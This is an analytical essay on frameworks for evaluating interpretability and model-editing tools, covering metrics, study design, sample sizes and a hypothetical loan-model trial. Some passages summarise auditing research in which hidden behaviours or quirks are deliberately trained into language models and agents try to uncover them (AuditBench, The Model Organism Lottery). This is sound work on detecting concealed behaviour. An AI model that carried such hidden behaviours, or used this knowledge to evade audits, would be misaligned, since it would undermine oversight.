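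In *Visualizing Interpretability*, Davis (2025) surveyed machine learning researchers about their needs and then built a prototype for viewing neuron activations. The published chart of survey answers shows two responses, and Davis followed up by interviewing one doctoral researcher. Davis concluded that existing tools are fragmented and give too little support for analysing single neurons. This may well be true, but so few answers cannot show how common the problem is. The interviewee also worried that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools, which would matter more than any missing feature. Davis describes the prototype as unfinished and plans a wider survey and usability tests.

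*Seven guiding scenarios for information visualization evaluation* (Lam, Bertini and colleagues, 2011) reviewed over 800 publications and grouped evaluations by purpose. Four of the seven scenarios concern individual users: how they reason with data, how well they perform, what they think of the tool, and what their working environment is like. The other three cover communication, collaboration and automated evaluation of visualisations. Researchers who know what question they want to answer can find the matching scenario and copy methods from existing studies. Because the scenarios come from past practice, they are less help with questions that visualisation researchers had seldom asked, such as whether a user's change to a model was correct.

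*Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (Shneiderman and Plaisant, 2006) recommends in-depth case studies for evaluating long-term use. Researchers use observation, interviews and activity logs to document how experts use a tool and whether they achieve their professional goals. *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, from HCIL, the University of Maryland laboratory behind the method, notes that analysts with confidential data can take part by reporting their use and its benefits in general terms, which would suit banks and hospitals. The GAM Changer team planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a hospital, and this could have been a study of this kind. Such studies usually lack a comparison group, though. If sepsis care improved during the study, new staff or a new treatment protocol might be the reason.

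These visualisation frameworks were written for tools that display data, where the user's actions don't change a model. A 2019 workshop with over 80 participants considered systems where the user's actions do change the model. *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2020) presents four challenges drawn from the workshop's discussions.

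The hardest part of evaluating these tools is working out what caused an improvement. If loan officers edit a model and its decisions improve, the improvement could come from the training algorithm, the officers' knowledge, or repeated adjustments between the two. Researchers can compare the officers alone, the model alone and both together, but separating them may remove the interaction that produced the improvement. Users also change their goals as they see the system's suggestions, so the standard for success can change during a study.

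Another challenge is that success has several dimensions. In one project, agronomists building models of biological processes gave up some accuracy to get simpler formulas that they could interpret. That choice would count as a failure if accuracy were the only measure. People also respond inconsistently to uncertain predictions and may then give the model poor feedback. Users may also train models on private health data that evaluators are not allowed to see, so the evaluators have to test the system on substitute data. Finally, researchers lack guidelines and reliable measures for such systems. Boukhelifa and colleagues suggest research directions for all four challenges but no procedure that a tool's designer could follow.

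### Who takes part and what researchers measure

Ziadeh and Knoche classify studies of AI-assisted data analysis by three questions. *Who* covers what the user knows about the subject, data analysis and AI. *Why* covers the purpose, such as diagnosing a present condition, predicting a future one or explaining a past one, and whether users begin with a hypothesis. *What* covers the type of data, the number of variables and how clear-cut the cases are.

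In one review, 12 of 41 papers tested the system with the domain experts it was designed for. The review's method section gives the total as 37 studies, and the table probably reaches 41 by listing a study again for each extra task. On either count, only about three in ten used the intended experts. Only one study reported how complex its task was, and only one reported how severe its cases were, so a reader can't tell whether two studies disagree because of the tools or because one had harder cases.

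The classification helps explain one of the conflicts from the previous section. Nine studies found that users followed AI advice too readily, and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find over-reliance all used domain experts doing tasks from their own field. Where studies with experts and realistic tasks did find it, the effect was much weaker. The choice of participants and tasks may therefore explain the conflict, but this comparison rests on a handful of studies that differed in other ways. For example, most of those that found over-reliance asked people to predict the future, which is harder than diagnosis. Testing the same tool and task on both experts and crowd workers would separate these causes.

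Participants look much better chosen in the healthcare review, where 75 of the 82 studies included people with medical training. This is partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. Only three studies examined how people with a health condition used explanations.

The reviewers started with a framework of 30 properties of explanations, users and systems, coded each study against it, and revised it as they went. The counts show what researchers focused on.

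| What the study measured | Studies out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | about 30 |
| Users' performance on the task | 23 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Users' sense of control over the system | 4 |
| Willingness to hand decisions to the system | 2 |
| Whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning | 1 |

The figure for understanding makes the evaluations look stronger than they were, because 17 studies relied on users' own reports and only two used questionnaires to find out how users thought the system worked. The last row may miss tests of faithfulness for some of these methods, because the reviewers left out papers that evaluated explanations only with automatic measures. Still, researchers almost never checked in the same study that an explanation was faithful and that people could use it. A study that doesn't check faithfulness may be measuring how well people understand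 a false explanation.

Evaluations have rarely covered editing. Fifty studies examined decision support, and none examined learning how to adjust a system's behaviour. In the only study of model auditing, health experts inspected a model and could remove problematic risk curves. Eighteen systems had interactive elements, but only two of those studies measured whether users felt in control, which is different from whether they made correct changes.

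Most teams wrote their own questionnaires and hardly any reused questions from earlier work, so combining their results is difficult. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues propose five steps for planning a study:

1. Choose properties that suit the users, the task and the system.
2. Check whether sound measures for them exist.
3. Identify those that need no explicit feedback from users.
4. Rank the rest by importance and by how much time users have.
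5. Check that the final selection still answers the research question.

These steps should prevent some poor studies, such as one that gives 20 questions to clinicians who only have five minutes. The reviewers have not yet tested whether the steps lead to better evaluations.

### AI agents as users

People are no longer the only users of interpretability tools. AI agents now write descriptions of features, search for them and analyse circuits. SAEScientist-Bench, which Tan and colleagues released in September 2026, measures how well they search. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and access to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It writes its own test sentences, up to 64 per request, sees which features respond, and finally submits one feature. The benchmark compares that feature with one chosen by experts, using texts and prompts that the agent has not seen:

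- *Rank* is 100 × 2E / (A + E), where E and A are the average positions of the expert's and the agent's features when all features are sorted by their response to texts about the concept. If the expert's feature is third on average and the agent's ninth, the score is 50.
- *Activation* is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), with a minimum of zero. The AUC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. An AUC of 0.95 scores 90.
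- *Steering* uses a language model's ratings, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the answers express the concept. The score is the gain over the better of two controls, no steering and a random direction, as a percentage of 4. A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 scores 30.

The overall score is the average of the three. Kimi K3 did best of the ten agents with 65.82, against 85.56 for the experts' features.

The search records are as informative as the scores. In the search for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate on "Copycat killer" and rejected it because it responded even more strongly to that phrase than to sentences about cats. But in one search for a Portuguese feature, the agent chose a candidate that scored 3.81 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English translation. The agent had designed the right test but misread the result, much as some data scientists explained away the spike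 at age 38.

The steering score does not penalise broken text. In a task about property listings, Kimi K3 chose a feature that steered more strongly than a more selective alternative but broke 52.5% of the answers, compared with 32.5% for the alternative. The benchmark records such failures separately, and both figures matter when choosing a feature for practical use. All the agents used the same text interface, which makes the comparison between them fairer but leaves untested whether a different tool would have helped.

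### What the frameworks cover

In the table below, "yes" means a framework offers a way to test or describe something, and "partly" means it covers one aspect or raises the problem without a method.

| Framework | Model | Explanation | Display | User | Task | Edit | Long-term use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Munzner | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
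| Lam and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Shneiderman and Plaisant | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boukhelifa and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ziadeh and Knoche | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Tan and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Agents only | Yes | Partly | No |

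No row in the table has a "yes" in the column for edits. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues include users' sense of control, and Tan and colleagues test steering, but neither group tests whether a lasting change was justified or what else it altered.

Methods for studying long-term use exist, but they come from frameworks that don't evaluate the model or its explanations. A field study following Munzner's approach could show that physicians had happily used an editor for a year without revealing that the curves they edited were wrong. The healthcare framework could reveal errors in the model and its explanations, but it doesn't test what happens after the first session.

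## What a formal evaluation framework would need to contain

A complete evaluation has to test what a tool displays, how people use it and how their edits change the model. The framework below combines methods from several fields to cover all three. It is not an established standard and has no track record as a whole.

A counterexample justifies each part of the framework by describing a tool that would pass every other test and still fail in a way that matters. The counterexamples are hypothetical unless a study is named. Most involve a bank that scores loan applications with an additive model and lets its credit analysts edit the model's curves.

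### What to fix before the study

Researchers should write down eight things before they collect any data.

| What to fix | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model and data | The editor works well on a model with 8 curves, and the bank buys it for one with 80 |
| Explanation method | The team tests exact curves, then releases a faster version that estimates them |
| Display | Analysts read the curves correctly on a shared vertical scale, but the released version stretches each curve to fill its panel |
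| Permitted actions | Analysts in the study can only drag curves, while the released version also lets them delete terms |
| User group | Data scientists do well with the editor, and the bank gives it to branch managers |
| Task | Analysts repair a fault when someone tells them which curve to check, but at work nobody does |
| Claim under test | The team measures twelve outcomes and advertises the one that improved |
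| Comparison | The editor beats a spreadsheet that leaves out half the information |

The seventh row is needed because, if a tool has no effect and the team tests twelve independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. For the user group, Ziadeh and Knoche recommend reporting people's knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI separately, because a credit analyst may be an expert in credit but a beginner in AI.

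The choice of comparison determines what a good result means. Comparing the editor with no tool tests the combined effect of its interaction and any extra information it provides. Comparing it with a static version that shows the same information tests the effect of the interaction. Hossain and colleagues came close to this by comparing ExCritique with a spreadsheet that had the same images, scores and supporting details but no interactive filtering. A placebo explanation, such as curves from a different model, looks like the real one but contains nothing true about the model being studied. If analysts do equally well with the placebo, the content of the real explanation did not help them.

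Some published studies use weak comparisons. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, or 0.70% of those examined, included tests of their claims with people. Some of those tests asked participants to choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

### Measures of the explanation and its users

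A framework would need to test **faithfulness**, which is whether a tool's explanation matches what the model uses. A tool might attribute refusals to a short time in the job when the model uses age. Because the two rise together among the bank's applicants, analysts could still predict the scores well, know how accurate they are and make good decisions, even though the refusal letters would give a false reason.

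One measure compares the model's score f(x) for each case with the score s(x) that the explanation implies:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − s(x))² / Σ(f(x) − average f)²

A perfect match scores 1. In the example, the tool could score nearly 1 on ordinary applicants, so researchers also need to run the intervention test, changing age while holding time in the job constant.

An explanation can have a high R² and still be hard to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra queried medical models and wrote a simplified formula for each. Its formulas had a higher average R² than an analyst's (0.976 compared with 0.959), but they were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42.

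The framework would need to measure how much a tool helps participants predict the model's output for cases they have not seen before. Researchers would divide the tool's improvement over the comparison by the largest improvement possible, as Mayne and colleagues did for language models.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the counterexample, an explanation that is faithful but does not help many of its readers. In the experiment, 200 people saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured highlight marked that stretch. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so people needed the highlight. After 20 practice lines with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 more without the highlight.

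| Overlap between the highlight and the true stretch | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even among the 51 people who saw perfect highlights, many performed close to chance and only 14 could name the pattern. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. A better faithfulness score may therefore not help users if the explanation is still too inaccurate to use.

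AI agents can also fail to benefit from correct evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) gave an agent various tools for uncovering behaviours that researchers had trained into 56 language models. Some tools produced accurate clues but did not help the agent, because it neglected the tools, could not separate the clues from noise, or did not turn the clues into a hypothesis.

**Calibration error.** Imagine a tool that raises analysts' accuracy at predicting the model from 60% to 75% and their confidence from 60% to 95%. Their decisions look good in a short trial with few faults, but at work they stop checking. To detect this, researchers ask for a confidence level with every prediction, group the predictions by confidence and compute

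calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose an analyst makes 20 predictions with 60% confidence and gets 12 right, then makes 20 with 90% confidence and gets 13 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.25, so the error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Someone who gives 62.5% confidence every time and gets 25 of the 40 right has an error of zero, but constant confidence does not show which predictions need checking. Researchers should therefore also report whether confidence was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The same method works for people's confidence in the model's answers. The measure that Karny and colleagues call calibration error leaves out confidence, so it cannot replace this one.

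**Gain in decision quality.** A tool can help people predict a model without improving their decisions, as the apartment-price experiments showed.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by the decisions it leads to. Researchers first assign a payoff to each combination of an action and the true situation. In their example, a biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy 0, and no biopsy 0.5. The measure is then

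gain = average payoff with the tool − average payoff with the comparison

Before anyone takes part, Guo and colleagues also compute a ceiling on how much any explanation could improve decisions. It is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information about each patient, minus the payoff of one who treats all patients alike. On a set of hospital records and chest X-rays, the ceiling was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff from treating everyone alike. If it is close to zero, researchers should choose another task, because no explanation could make much difference.

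They also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs. It can only help people who do not make full use of the information they have. A tool for editing models may also help by letting users add knowledge that the records lack.

**Time and workload.** A tool that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% but takes 25 minutes per application instead of 5 reduces the number of correct decisions per hour from 9.6 to 2.2. Software can record the time. Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Hossain and colleagues' participants rated the workload at an average of 27.0 out of 100 with ExCritique and 27.8 with the spreadsheet, so the extra views did not noticeably add to the effort.

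### Measures of an edit

Evaluating edits requires six further measures. In the table, f₀ is the model before the edit, f₁ is the model after it, and f\* is the correct model. Researchers know f\* if they created the fault themselves, as described below.

| Measure | Formula | A tool that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target | 1 − (total gap between f₁ and f\*) / (total gap between f₀ and f\*), over the affected cases | The editor limits how far a curve can move, so most of the fault remains |
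| Effect on other cases | Share of other cases whose decision changes, and the average change in their scores | An edit meant for 50 applicants also changes the decisions on 400 others |
| Effect on subgroups | Largest rise in any group's error rate | Errors fall from 12% to 11% overall but rise from 12% to 20% among the tenth of applicants who are under 25 |
| Persistence | Success after retraining / success before it | The bank retrains the model every month, and the fault returns |
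| Reversibility | Largest gap between f₀ and the model after someone undoes the edit | The edit proves to be a mistake, but the editor has overwritten the old curve |
| Record of reasons | Share of edits for which an independent reviewer can tell from the log what changed and why | A year later, a new analyst mistakes the repaired curve for a fault and changes it back |

The success score is 1 for a complete repair, 0 for no improvement, and negative if the edit makes the fault worse. To measure persistence, researchers retrain the model on records that still contain the fault and check whether the tool applies the edit again. Neither this test nor the undo test needs participants. For a language model, the cases are prompts, and the target should include prompts that reword the edited fact and prompts that ask about its consequences.

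A correct edit can also cause trouble for people who had learned how the old model behaved. Boukhelifa and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate model led to worse joint decisions because the update conflicted with users' expectations. Researchers should therefore also test people who use the edited model but did not make the edit.

### Rules for drawing conclusions

Researchers should randomly assign analysts to the editor or the comparison condition. If analysts choose for themselves, the more skilled ones may choose the editor, which will then appear to produce better repairs even if it has no effect.

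The tasks also need known answers. Accuracy on past records cannot certify a corrective edit, so researchers plant a fault and see who finds it. Liu and Yang's study is a good model for this. They trained eight models on patient records from a large stroke trial and made three faulty copies of each by adding an error to the output:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

In one copy, δ lowered the log-odds of a bad outcome by 1 for a subgroup of patients, which turns a risk of 20% into about 8%. In another, it reversed the effect of an established risk factor. In the third, it added a sudden jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without being told which were faulty, and a program judged its reports by rules fixed in advance.

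It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. But 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked failed the check, and it reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models. A tool that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate, so a test also needs to include sound models and a count of false reports.

Before the first run of their study, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages exposed the code that added the fault, and they removed this clue. An editor's history panel could reveal a fault in the same way. Most of the failed reports described something real but small in the model. An analyst might similarly repair a genuine flaw that the researchers never planted, and the formulas would count the repair as damage. Experts who do not know which tool an analyst used should review such changes.

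The framework should require tests on several models, because results from one may not apply to another. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it. Success hardly changed on models that had learned from example conversations. Anyone who tested only the first group would have concluded that the tools help. At least one of the models should also be real rather than simulated. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 papers that used simulated AI from their review because a simulation does not have the limitations of a real system.

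Researchers also need a separate test to show that an edit is harmless, because failing to find harm is not evidence of safety. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a 10-percentage-point loss in accuracy would matter. Between 70% and 55% overlap, they could rule out a loss that large. Between 100% and 85%, the estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain, so they called the result inconclusive.

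### How many people a study needs

For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the effect size, measured as in the chatbot trial. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For the chatbot displays' effect of 0.36, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.1296, or about 121 people per group.

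With seven people per group, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of √(15.68 / 7), or about 1.5. An exact calculation for such small groups gives about 1.6. If the true effect were 0.36, this study would have about a one in ten chance of detecting it. A significant result would also overstate the effect, because with seven people per group the observed effect must be at least 1.16 to reach significance, more than three times the true one.

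Many studies are too small by this standard. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of user studies at top venues such as CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. The median study had 20 participants, and a quarter had more than 46. With 46 people split into two groups, researchers can detect an effect size of about 0.8 or larger.

A study needs fewer participants if it measures everyone before the experiment. Karny and colleagues did this by having all participants chat without a display first. If the first and second scores correlate at 0.5, the number of participants needed per group falls by a quarter, from 121 to 91.

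Repeated measurements of the same person or model cannot replace a larger sample. If each of several units is measured *m* times and the results within a unit correlate at ρ, then *N* measurements are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Liu and Yang's study, the three runs on a faulty model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as 24. If 50 analysts each judge 20 applications and ρ is 0.3, their 1,000 judgements are worth about 149.

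### An imagined trial of a visual editor

Suppose a bank wants to test whether credit analysts repair faults in an additive loan model more completely by dragging curves than by typing new scores into a table. The numbers below are invented.

The researchers randomly assign 242 analysts to two equal groups. Both groups see the same curves, histograms and accuracy figures, and can make the same changes. One group drags the curves and sees the figures update immediately. The other sees static charts, types its changes and receives new charts after submitting them.

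Each analyst works on four copies of the model in random order. Three contain a fault that the researchers created by altering the training records, and the fourth is sound. For each faulty copy, the correct model is one trained on the unaltered records. Analysts know that some copies may need no repair. After editing, they predict the edited model's scores for new applicants and use it to make lending decisions on 100 past borrowers whose repayment record the bank knows. Every wrong decision counts the same, so the average payoff is the share of correct decisions.

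The main outcome is success on the target. The researchers also set a limit on harm before the trial, allowing dragging to change the decisions on other applicants by at most 1 percentage point more than typing does.

| Measure | Typing | Dragging | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the curves (R²) | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Success on the target | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) |
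| Other applicants' decisions changed | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points (1.2 to 2.8) |
| Largest rise in an age group's error rate | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 points (1.0 to 3.0) |
| Analysts who changed the sound model | 20% | 38% | 18 points (7 to 29) |
| Correct predictions of the edited model | 70% | 71% | 1 point (−3 to 5) |
| Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Correct lending decisions | 80% | 81% | 1 point (−1 to 3) |
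| Minutes per model | 22 | 14 | −8 (−10 to −6) |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 44 | −1 (−5 to 3) |

In both versions, undoing an edit restores the original model exactly. A reviewer can follow about 60% of the log entries in each group. Neither version reapplies its edits after retraining, so persistence is zero.

The data support the claim that analysts repaired these kinds of faults in this model faster and more completely by dragging. They do not show that dragging improved lending decisions or understanding. Dragging also failed the test for harm, because even the lower end of the interval, 1.2 points, is above the limit. The bank should not adopt this version, but it could test one that makes analysts review the affected applicants before saving.

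Analysts who dragged curves also changed the sound model more often, so their repairs may have been better because the editor made them more willing to change things, not because it helped them recognise faults. Researchers could test this by asking analysts how confident they were in each edit, then comparing the two groups' repairs at confidence levels where both made equally few unnecessary changes.

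The researchers repeat the trial with 242 other analysts and a model for credit card limits. The difference in success is now 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10). The gap between the two results is 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21), so the researchers can't conclude that the editor works on one model and not the other. Averaged over both models, the benefit is 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13). The bank can expect a small average benefit on models like these two, but can't predict the benefit on a third.

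### Objections

Few banks could spare 484 analysts for a trial, and few hospitals could spare that many doctors. Researchers can recruit enough people online, but those people seldom have the relevant expertise. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated in advance that it needed 318 people to compare explanations of credit-limit decisions, and recruited 320, but 81% of them reported less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit.

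A study needs fewer experts if it reserves them for questions that only they can answer. Software can test faithfulness, persistence and reversibility without participants, and members of the public can show whether a chart is readable. Having each expert use both versions also reduces the number needed. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 61 people in total are enough to detect an effect of 0.36, compared with 242 if each person uses only one version. The faults must differ between the two sessions, and half the people should start with each version, because finding one fault teaches people what to look for. Several hospitals could also run the same trial and pool their results. If researchers still cannot recruit enough experts, they should report a small study as a source of problems to fix and make no claim about the size of the benefit.

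Fixed tasks may also miss the main purpose of exploring a model, which is to notice something nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers can instead let people explore freely and check their findings afterwards. Liu and Yang did this with 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra reported in the sound models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the stroke trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. A standard statistical search produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. Among the relationships that passed a check on the original patients, the rates for the two lists were about the same, at 33% and 30%.

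Counting insights without checking them would have made the AI look far more productive than the statistical search. But checking doesn't show how important a finding is, and one discovery like the asthma pattern may be worth more than fifty minor ones. Experts therefore have to judge the importance of the confirmed findings without knowing which tool produced them.

The measures will often conflict, as they did in the imagined trial, and a single overall score would hide this. Suppose editor A has a success score of 0.60 and changes 3% of other decisions, B scores 0.50 and changes 1%, and C scores 0.45 and changes 2%. C is worse than B on both measures, so the bank can reject it. The choice between A and B depends on how much harm the bank will accept for a better repair. If the bank subtracts 0.03 from the success score for each percentage point of other decisions changed, A scores 0.51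 and B scores 0.47. If it subtracts 0.08, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.42. Boukhelifa and colleagues recommend comparing the options that remain after such elimination, known as the Pareto front, and involving users and domain experts in choosing the measures. A bank can also set minimum standards that no other strength can offset, such as an exact undo.

The most serious objection is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Liu and Yang's faults were large, and their instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. The only fault the AI missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

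For language models, the evidence for this objection is stronger. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Although they kept the quirks about equally strong, the training method greatly affected how easily tools could detect them from the models' internals. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards, as is usual in such tests.

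Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool that had helped to expose planted behaviours, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. An AI agent had to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter a behaviour that the model had developed naturally. None of the tools made the agent's predictions better than they were when it read only the conversation. Planted behaviours tend to leave traces that are out of place in the conversation, whereas something in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour. The tools often revealed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

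Planted faults are still useful for rejecting tools, because a tool that can't expose a large, known fault is unlikely to expose a subtle one. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that a tool works, but researchers can strengthen it by varying the size of the faults and how they plant them, and by including kinds that participants aren't told to expect. They should also add real faults found in earlier investigations, such as the asthma term in the pneumonia model, and recruit participants who haven't heard of them.
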